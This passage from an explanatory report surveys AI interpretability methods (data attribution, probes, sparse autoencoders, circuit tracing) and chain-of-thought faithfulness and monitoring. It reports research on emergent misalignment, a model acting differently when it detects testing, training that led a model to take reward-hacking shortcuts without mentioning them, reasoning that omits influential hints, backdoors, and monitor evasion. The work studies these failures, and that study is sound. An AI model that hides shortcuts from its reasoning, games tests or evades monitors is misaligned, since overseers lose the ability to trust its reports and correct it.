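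How widely influence is spread across training examples must also depend on the question. If a model recites a page of *1984*, the words came from copies of the book. A model that states an obscure fact may have learned it from one or two pages. A polite refusal to refund a ticket probably reflects millions of polite refusals, so no single example accounts for it.

### Uses that need only groups

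Defenders of attribution can reply that developers want to know which part of the data to remove, keep or inspect, and seldom need to identify a single source. An imperfect ranking may be good enough for those decisions, and developers can check the result by retraining on the chosen data and measuring the model's behaviour.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples and ranked the examples with several attribution methods. Retraining without the highest-ranked examples made the models' answers substantially less "evil", as judged by another language model, while retraining on only those examples made them worse.

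One method replaces the single test answer with a concept, such as "evil", represented as a direction in the model's activations. This is meant to stop the ranking from favouring examples that merely share words with one answer. The method performed best in its developers' tests, but much simpler shortcuts often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. The fastest shortcut, which measures how strongly each training example activates the "evil" direction, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for influence functions.

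Attribution can also help developers choose training data for a particular task. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on general instructions, aiming to make it good at summarising conversations. At each step, they dropped the half of the batch whose gradients least resembled those of the target task. The best version of this method reduced the model's perplexity on the task, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, from 6.31 to 5.11.

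Influence scores are not always necessary for choosing training data. Dagli and colleagues used several methods to choose 1,000 training examples for each of 66 tasks. The average score was 43.0 with random choices, 49.7 with STRIDE and 49.5 with TF-IDF, a simple formula for matching distinctive words. Finding text that resembles the task may often be enough.

A method that examines the model can be more useful for diagnosis. Dagli and colleagues planted copies of mathematics test questions in a model's fine-tuning data and tried to detect them. A gradient method found 62% of the copies, and combining it with STRIDE raised this to 74%. AirRep found more, but it found them about equally often whether or not the model had memorised the question, so its results were little help in judging whether the copies had affected the model.

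An airline that fine-tunes a model on its own transcripts is in a good position to use these methods because it has all the fine-tuning data, the training run is short, and the learning rate is probably low. If the help desk starts refusing valid refunds, the airline can rank the transcripts by their estimated influence on the refusals, remove the top thousand, and retrain to see whether the refusals stop. The novelist has no comparable check, because nobody will retrain a leading model without her book to find out what it contributed, and even if someone did, the difference might be too small to measure.

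## Reading a model's internal computation

Even a perfect list of influential training documents would not show how the airline's model got from the passenger's message to a refusal. To find that out, researchers have to examine the model's activations as it processes her message, which they call mechanistic interpretability. Anyone with the model can print the activations, but nobody can understand them just by looking at them. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic describes the strategies a model learns in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

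### Why the numbers are hard to read

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token in the input, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. If *h*ₗ₋₁ is the list before layer *l*, the list after it is

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens, so the numbers for "refund" can reflect a date earlier in the message. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the information at each token separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. It consists of many simple units called neurons.

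A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't work out what a model is computing just by labeling each neuron with one idea. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions (the numbers that make up its internal state) by giving each concept a direction instead of its own neuron.

Suppose a tiny model has two neurons but needs to represent three concepts: refunds, baggage and weather. It can assign them directions spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To get a reading of how strongly a concept is present, we can multiply the activations by the concept's direction, number by number, and add the results. For a message about refunds, the activations are (1, 0). The reading is 1 for refunds and −0.5 for each of the others, so ignoring negative readings gives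 the right answer. For a message about refunds and baggage, the activations are the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), and each has a reading of 0.5. If all three concepts are present, their directions cancel out and every reading is zero.

The scheme therefore works as long as few concepts are present at once. It also makes individual neurons hard to interpret, since the first neuron changes for all three concepts. A real model has thousands of dimensions, which leave room for far more directions than dimensions, with little interference between them.

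Barez and colleagues stress that superposition has not been established in large models. Neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for every concept. Some concepts also do not correspond to a single direction, so methods that look only for directions may miss them.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. Suppose the airline wants to know whether its model distinguishes refundable tickets from non-refundable ones. The airline labels a thousand conversations by ticket type and records the activations *h* at one layer for each. It then trains a simple classifier, *ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are learned numbers and *g* turns the result into a probability. The classifier can then predict the ticket type in any new conversation, and the airline can measure its accuracy on conversations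 left out of training.

A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it when it decides on a refund. The probe may have learned something else, such as the price, if refundable tickets usually cost more. The airline can test whether the model uses the information by adding the probe's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, and checking whether the answers change. Changing a model's behaviour in this way is called steering.

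Probes need little enough computation to run while a model is in use, and they can sometimes find what ordinary testing misses. Barez and colleagues cite research that used activations to detect the hidden behaviour of models with a planted backdoor. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes are "a really simple, really boring technique" that works. Their main limitation is that somebody must first think of the property to look for and find labelled examples of it.

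### Activation patching

Activation patching directly tests whether an activation affects a model's output. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes.

Suppose two messages to the help desk are identical except that one flight was 12 days ago and the other 45, and that the model refuses only the second request. The researcher records the activations for the 12-day message. She then runs the 45-day message again but overwrites the output of one component, such as the MLP in layer 10, with the recorded values. The effect of the component is

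effect = *M*(normal run) − *M*(patched run)

where *M* is a score for the output, here how strongly the model favours refusing. If the score falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 3, and this component evidently carries information about the date that matters to the refusal. If the score stays at 4, the component may be irrelevant, or another component may supply the same information.

Repeating the test for every component and connection can take a very large number of runs. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effects of all connections from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. Like influence functions, it approximates a curved relationship with a straight line, so its estimates can be wrong.

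A circuit is a set of connected components that produce a behaviour. One of the best-understood circuits completes repeated sequences, such as predicting C after "A B C A B". It uses two attention heads, which are units that move information between tokens. One head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C contains a trace of the first B. The other, called an induction head, searches for a position with a trace of the current token, B, and copies the token there, C. In a small model with two layers of attention and no MLPs, these heads are enough to produce the behaviour. Larger models do something similar but more complicated.

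The account is less complete for most behaviours. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, though they cite no study for this range. Patching whole components also has limited explanatory value, because it can show that layer 10's MLP matters but not what the MLP computes.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to break activations into parts that a person can understand. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. An encoder *E* turns the activation *h* into a list of feature strengths, *z* = *E*(*h*), and a decoder *D* turns the strengths back into an approximation of *h*. Training minimises

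‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by *λ*, a number the researcher chooses. This term pushes most strengths to zero.

Reducing one term tends to increase the other. Suppose the autoencoder can describe an activation with 20 features whose strengths add up to 20, leaving an error of 1, or with 10 features whose strengths add up to 12, leaving an error of 3. If *λ* is 0.1, the totals are 3 and 4.2, so training favours the longer and more accurate description. If *λ* is 0.5, the totals are 11 and 9, so training favours the shorter one. A shorter description is easier to understand but leaves out more of what the model computed.

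Penalising strength also makes features look weaker than they are. Newer versions avoid this by keeping only the *k* strongest features, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150.

The result is a list of unnamed active features for each token. To name a feature, a researcher or another language model looks at the texts that activate it most and describes what they have in common. Many features are much easier to describe than neurons.

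The dictionary depends partly on how the researcher trained it, however. Barez and colleagues report several problems:

- In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of the features never or almost never activate.
- A larger dictionary splits features. A feature for "bank" may become one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is helpful, or several that merely detect the word in different contexts.
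- A specific feature can absorb part of a general one. A feature for words starting with S may fail to activate on "short" because a feature for "short" activates instead.
- Training again on the same data from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of the features, though common and clear ones tend to return.

It is harder to claim that a model "has" a certain feature if another equally good dictionary lacks it, because the feature may be only one convenient way to describe the activations. Researchers can get better evidence by suppressing or strengthening the feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the feature's name suggests.

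### Tracing one answer

A list of active features does not show how one leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a method that Anthropic developed to show these connections. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret.

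To study one prompt, the researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed as they were in the original run and add error terms equal to the difference between the real activations and the replacement's. The adjusted replacement gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but only because of the error terms.

With attention fixed, a feature with strength *a* contributes *aw* to the input of a later feature, where *w* is the weight of the connection between them. Software calculates these contributions and draws an attribution graph, with features as nodes and contributions as arrows. The graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the software keeps only those that affect the output most.

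*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method, with 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first and then its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

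The researchers grouped related features by hand and gave each group a name. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activated a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then both strengthened "say Austin". So far this was only a hypothesis about the real model, because the graph describes the replacement. The researchers tested it by changing the features' strengths in Claude itself:

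| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weakened, while "Texas" hardly changed |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's completion was no longer a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

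For the last test, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from the same question about Oakland. This is the most convincing result, because the answer followed the substituted state even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The step through Texas therefore affects the answer.

The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", which suggests that the model combines two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut. The tests in the table do not isolate the shortcut, because suppressing "Dallas" weakens both routes. The swap suggests only that the shortcut was too weak to keep the answer at "Austin" after "California" replaced "Texas".

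To suppress a group of features in these tests, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original strength, which is a stronger intervention than switching it off. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that they typically try an intervention at several layers and use the layer where it has the largest effect. The tests are therefore good evidence that one group influences another in the predicted direction, but weaker evidence of how much it does so in a normal run.

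Some traces reveal steps that don't appear in the output. When Claude wrote a second line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a different line ending in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

### What a trace leaves out

The Dallas example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs explained only a small part of what the model was doing.

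One reason is that the replacement model is a rough copy. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the error was 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the small model's replacement without error terms, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test left out tokens that the original predicted with at least 80% confidence, which made it harder. The researchers do not give a comparable figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

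In an attribution graph, the part of the computation that remains unexplained appears as error nodes, which still affect other features. These nodes can hide almost everything of interest. In one test, Claude refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for software that steals passwords. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

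The graph also doesn't explain how attention patterns form, because the method holds them fixed. When Claude was asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered B. The graph attributed this mainly to a feature for text that follows "(B)". It did not show how the model had picked out 1945, because that happened in the attention patterns. A graph of a help desk's refusal may well have the same gap. If the model compares the date in a passenger's message with a rule in the pasted policy, much of the important computation probably happens in attention.

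A graph normally shows only active features, but an answer may depend on an inactive one. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, which seem to be active by default until features for a familiar name suppress them. To explain why Claude made up an answer, a researcher has to pick out these "can't answer" features from millions of inactive ones and ask why they were inactive.

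The names that researchers give features can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check their names for addition features by testing each feature on every pair of numbers up to 99. They found that one feature they had thought was for sums ending in 5 was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Features for refusals or honesty are much vaguer, and nobody can test them on every possible input. Some concepts that seem simple don't match any single feature. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them.

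A replacement model can also reproduce the original model's activations through different steps. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a replacement with a separate transcoder for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged these steps into one. Its graph is easier to read, but it is wrong if the original model works through the separate steps.

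Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely the two models agree by making the same change in both. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. In another test, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the first feature. An arrow in the graph is therefore a useful hypothesis, but a long chain of arrows needs testing at each step.

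Even careful work on very small networks can produce an explanation that fits the evidence but is incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies on networks trained to perform group operations, a type of abstract arithmetic. One team published an explanation of the algorithm the networks had learned, a second argued for a different explanation, and a third showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader one.

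Tracing also takes a lot of expert time. According to Lindsey and colleagues, someone with practice can often spot the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture after one to two hours, but testing it can take longer. At two hours each, tracing a thousand refusals would take one person about a year. The transcoder also requires a lot of compute. For Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model, Barez and colleagues put it at about 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. The transcoder's size grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, so the compute required rises steeply for larger models.

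### Putting activations into words

Other methods translate activations directly into language, without identifying features or circuits first. The oldest, the logit lens, takes a middle layer's activations and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into scores for each possible next token. This shows which token the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. The result can be misleading because middle layers may not use the same format as the last one. A version called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but it tends to show the final answer early and hide the intermediate steps.

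A 2026 method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change at a middle layer affects the final layer at the current and later tokens, averaged over many prompts. It then lists the words that the current activations make the model more likely to produce, including words the model may not write until later. According to Barez and colleagues, the method is useful for studying planning and multi-step reasoning, and researchers can use the directions it finds to steer the model. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it gave informative results only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. The lens also shows only single tokens, so a reader who sees "photo" can't tell whether the model is representing a photograph or photoperiodism.

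A language model can also describe an activation in words. In Patchscopes, a researcher gives the model a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces the activation at the question mark with the one she wants to understand. The model continues the pattern by naming what that activation represents. The result may be distorted because the model was not trained with replaced activations. LatentQA therefore trains a second model to describe activations. Its training data pairs activations, recorded while the first model processes known instructions, with questions and answers about those instructions.

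These trained translators, called activation verbalisers, are the easiest interpretability tools to use, because anyone can ask them a question in plain English. People may also trust them too much more easily than they would other tools. A verbaliser can work out the original prompt from the activations and then make a reasonable guess at how a model would respond to it. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which models passed the standard tests for verbalisers without any access to the activations. In another study they cite, AI agents with tools that read activations predicted how a model would behave in changed circumstances no better than agents that had only the transcript.

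Suppose a verbaliser reports that the help desk is refusing a claim because it is 45 days old. The passenger could have guessed this reason from the conversation, so the report is evidence about the model's computation only if changing the activations that supposedly represent the delay also changes the refusal.

### Who can use these methods

All of these methods need white-box access, which means access to the model's weights and activations and not just to its replies. They differ in what the researcher does with it:

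| Method | What the researcher does inside the model | What she has to train |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Reads activations | A small classifier |
| Activation patching | Reads and overwrites activations | Nothing |
| Sparse autoencoder | Reads activations for a large body of text | The autoencoder |
| Circuit tracing | Reads and overwrites activations, and computes gradients | A transcoder for the whole model |
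| Logit lens | Reads activations and the output weights | Nothing |
| Jacobian lens | Reads activations and the output weights, and computes gradients | Nothing |
| Patchscopes | Reads and overwrites activations | Nothing |
| LatentQA | Reads activations | A second language model |

An airline that runs an open-weight model can use any of these methods. It may not have to pay for all the training they require, since researchers have published sparse autoencoders for several open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. If the airline rents a closed model, it can use these methods only if the developer provides access to the model's internals. Outsiders cannot repeat the Dallas experiment on Claude, but they can run the same method on an open-weight model.

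### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to understand models completely. The original goal was to reverse-engineer a network, as a programmer might recover a finished program's source code. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of this goal "probably dead".

In December 2025, Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which can be tested on today's models and resemble problems researchers expect later. Nanda recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting and probes, and developing complex ones only when those fail.

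The best argument for this approach is that a tool can be useful, and can be shown to be useful, long before anyone has a full theory of the model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs that it was being tested, which made its safety tests harder to interpret. Researchers found a direction in the activations associated with this awareness and suppressed it to see how the model behaved without it. They did not need to know how the model recognised a test. Nanda (2025) uses this case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that simple steering can work better than more complex methods. Proxy tasks also expose methods that produce attractive explanations but no practical benefit. Barez and colleagues note, for example, that ordinary prompting often controls a model's behaviour better than changing its activations.

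The researcher Leo Gao has made the opposing case, summarised by Barez and colleagues, that partial tools find some problems but only a comprehensive understanding could rule out those nobody has thought to look for. A probe that works on today's models may also fail without warning on later models or unfamiliar inputs, and steering directions often work less well on new tasks. Gao accepts that current methods are far from complete. He proposes starting with loose measures of how faithful an explanation is and tightening them as methods improve.

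Lindsey and colleagues' assessment of their own method supports Gao's point about absence. They think it might catch a hidden goal or a deception, but they see "a very significant likelihood" that it would miss the important computation. Finding nothing would therefore be only slight evidence that a model was safe.

Complete understanding may not be achievable. One possible route is to train models that are easier to understand from the start. In weight-sparse training, developers force most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron has few connections. Gao and colleagues found that this made the circuits for particular tasks much smaller, and that these circuits were both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. But at a given size the models performed worse, and they needed much more compute to train. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights also remains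 difficult, and the leading models have many thousands of times more. The cryptographic results on undetectable backdoors are a further reason to doubt that any general method will always find a backdoor that someone has deliberately hidden.

The disagreement is partly about which claims people need to make. The airline can investigate wrongful refusals with partial tools, because it knows what it is looking for and can check whether a fix works. A government that wants proof that a model contains no dangerous hidden behaviour needs something much closer to what Gao wants, which no current method can provide for a large model.

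## What a model's written reasoning reveals

An expert may need hours to trace one answer through a model's activations, but many current models also write text that looks like an account of how they reached the answer, and anyone can read it in minutes. Before it replies, a reasoning model writes a long passage, called a chain of thought, in which it breaks the problem into steps, tries approaches and checks results. Developers encourage this mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely.

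As *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out, models write out their reasoning mainly because doing so improves their performance, and the use of that reasoning as evidence is a by-product.

### Reasoning the model needs and reasoning it adds afterwards

A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it produces the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can start the next step from there. On a hard problem, the written reasoning may therefore be part of the computation.

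In one example from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), changing a step in a model's written reasoning changed its answer. The question described an imaginary population in which 30% of people own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, and asked what share of the population owns at least four. The model wrote that 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%, although the question still said 24%.

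But a model can also be certain to give a particular answer before it writes any reasoning. Text written after that point is called post-hoc reasoning. To measure how common it is, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. They also inserted mistakes, as in the TV question. These are four of their eight tests:

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting the reasoning short | Answers changed by a mistake |
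|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The last two columns average the results over the different places where the researchers cut off the reasoning or inserted a mistake. On the science questions the model hardly used its reasoning, probably because it could answer without it. A refund refusal may be more like these questions than the algebra, since applying a 30-day rule takes little calculation.

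Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing. However, larger models relied less on their reasoning in most of the tasks. The results are also old, and the model's reasoning averaged only four sentences, while current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens.

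Post-hoc reasoning has no effect on the model's answer, so there is little reason to trust it, though it could still give the right reasons by luck or training. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that models needed relatively little of their reasoning to reach the same answer, but relied on it more when they split a question into smaller ones. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupted steps at different positions to find where in the text they influence the answer most.

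### Hint tests

Even reasoning that a model depends on can leave out something important. Since 2023, researchers have tested for this by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint toward a particular answer the second time. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and several kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer suggested by a written hint. Young used two methods to measure how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second counted reasoning as acknowledging the hint if it contained telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and sent the rest to a panel of three other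 models.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
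| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap for the professor hint probably arises because a model can write that a professor favours B and that it will work the problem out for itself, and then argue for B. A reader would learn about the hint but not that it had changed the answer.

By Claude's count, the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference. The older DeepSeek R1 had a rate of 74.8%, but Young notes that Chen and colleagues reported only 39% for it in 2025. Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion, and the model may have changed between the two studies. These rates are therefore more useful for comparing models within one study than for measuring how complete a model's reasoning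 normally is.

A model may also switch to the hinted answer by chance, in which case its reasoning has no influence to report. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that corrects for this. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 50% of the time with the hint and 10% without it. The hint then accounts for (50 − 10)/50, or 80%, of those answers. If a reader of the reasoning attributes 60% of them to the hint, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. (The score can't exceed 1.)

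### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A few paragraphs can't describe everything a network computed, so leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest false. They ran hint tests on three fairly small models and found, like earlier researchers, that when a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. They then examined those cases in other ways.

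One approach was to generate the reasoning many times. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was a tag in the question or a pattern of black squares marking the answer.

They also measured whether the hint affected the answer directly or through the reasoning. Let *x* be the question and *c* the reasoning the model writes for it. With the hint added, the question becomes *x*ₕ and the reasoning becomes *c*ₕ. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

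direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

Suppose the hinted answer normally has a probability of 10%. Adding the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it raises the probability to 40%, a direct effect of 30 points. Removing the hint but inserting the reasoning the model wrote with it raises the probability to 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points. In the experiments with the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models, so the reasoning evidently influenced the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

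This is a good reply to the claim that all written reasoning is decoration, but it is less help to someone trying to learn what influenced an answer. Reasoning that a hint has steered towards B will contain arguments for B, and a reader who can't see the hint can't tell why the model favoured them. The passenger whose refund was refused gets only one attempt, so it doesn't help her that one of 16 might have mentioned the real reason. The measurements are also rough. Zaman and Srivastava used a model to detect mentions, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of their other tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

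### What happens when training penalises the text

If reasoning shows that a model is misbehaving, an obvious response is to penalise such reasoning during training. This can make matters worse.

Suppose a model earns one point when its program passes a set of tests. An attempt at a proper solution passes 20% of the time, while a shortcut, such as recognising the tests and returning the expected results, always passes. If a checker deducts half a point whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, proper attempts earn 0.2 points on average, shortcuts the model mentions earn 0.5, and shortcuts it doesn't mention earn 1. Training therefore favours taking the shortcut and leaving it out of the reasoning.

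Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting the terms alone would therefore have given the false impression that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

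In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, such terms stayed about as frequent. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a leading system. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. But the run shows how a developer could lose evidence of a problem while the problem grew.

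*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats making a model's reasoning easy to monitor as a goal of post-training. Zaman and Srivastava advise against simply rewarding models for mentioning planted hints, because a model might learn to report these hints without reporting the influences that matter in practice.

Some models can change how they write their reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for this ability did not yet exist. The ability might make reasoning easier to disguise, but the evidence is mixed. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between this ability and how much their reasoning revealed depended on the instruction and the test.

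### The case for monitoring incomplete reasoning

A monitor is a person or, more often, a second language model that reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. It can catch a problem without a full explanation. If a model has to plan a data theft over many steps, a single sentence about copying the files may be enough for the monitor to flag it. The harder the task, the more of the plan the model is likely to have to write down.

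Hint tests give this argument some support. Young found that models acknowledged hints involving cheating more often than hints appealing to authority or consistency, and a monitor would mostly be looking for the first kind. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Such reasoning would be a very poor general account of what influenced the model, but it could still be useful to someone looking for harm.

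More direct tests measure what a monitor can work out from the reasoning without seeing the final answer. *The First Few Tokens Matter* tests whether the reasoning reveals an outside influence, the steps a task requires, or some property of the coming answer. The score for the last of these is the geometric mean of two rates: how often the monitor detects the property when it is present, and how often it correctly reports that the property is absent. A monitor that flags everything has rates of 100% and 0%, so it scores zero. One with rates of 90% and 40% scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

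In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether the reasoning contained everything needed to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on difficult tests. These scores are encouraging, but a well-written argument produced after the model had settled on its answer could also score highly, because the ratings do not test whether the text affected the answer. Emmons and colleagues present their method as a measure of how models reason by default and say that developers still need separate tests with models that deliberately try to evade a monitor.

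Monitoring works less well when an influence bypasses the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites MonitorBench, a set of tests in which monitors learned less from the reasoning when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an extra condition shaped the steps before it. Monitoring can also fail when the model needs the written reasoning, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, likewise reports research in which monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that developers should establish separately whether reasoning is faithful and whether it is useful to a monitor. That seems right, since DeepSeek R1's reasoning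 on the logic puzzles did badly on one of these and well on the other.

### What users see

Many providers of closed models show users only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes switching on the option to include the model's thoughts and receiving "thought summaries" instead of the original text. Another thread, *Massive Regression*, complains that summaries had replaced Gemini's full reasoning in AI Studio, Google's tool for building applications. The developer who posted it had used the full text to notice when the model misread a request, and could no longer do so.

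A summary of the reasoning adds another layer that outsiders can't check, because it may omit the one sentence that mattered and nobody can tell without the original. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites a study in which summaries and full reasoning helped a reader predict whether an answer was correct, but how much they helped varied substantially with the reader's ability and with whether the reader could see the prompt.

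The final answer is usually a poor substitute for the written reasoning. Young searched both for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, although answers are much shorter than reasoning and would leave most of it out anyway.

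If the airline runs an open-weight reasoning model, it can store the full reasoning behind every refusal and search it for references to the 30-day rule. If it rents a closed model, it may have only summaries to search. The passenger normally sees neither the reasoning nor the summaries. Any reason the help desk gives her comes from the final answer, where Young found the hints mentioned least.

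## Retrieval-augmented generation and whether its citations support the answer

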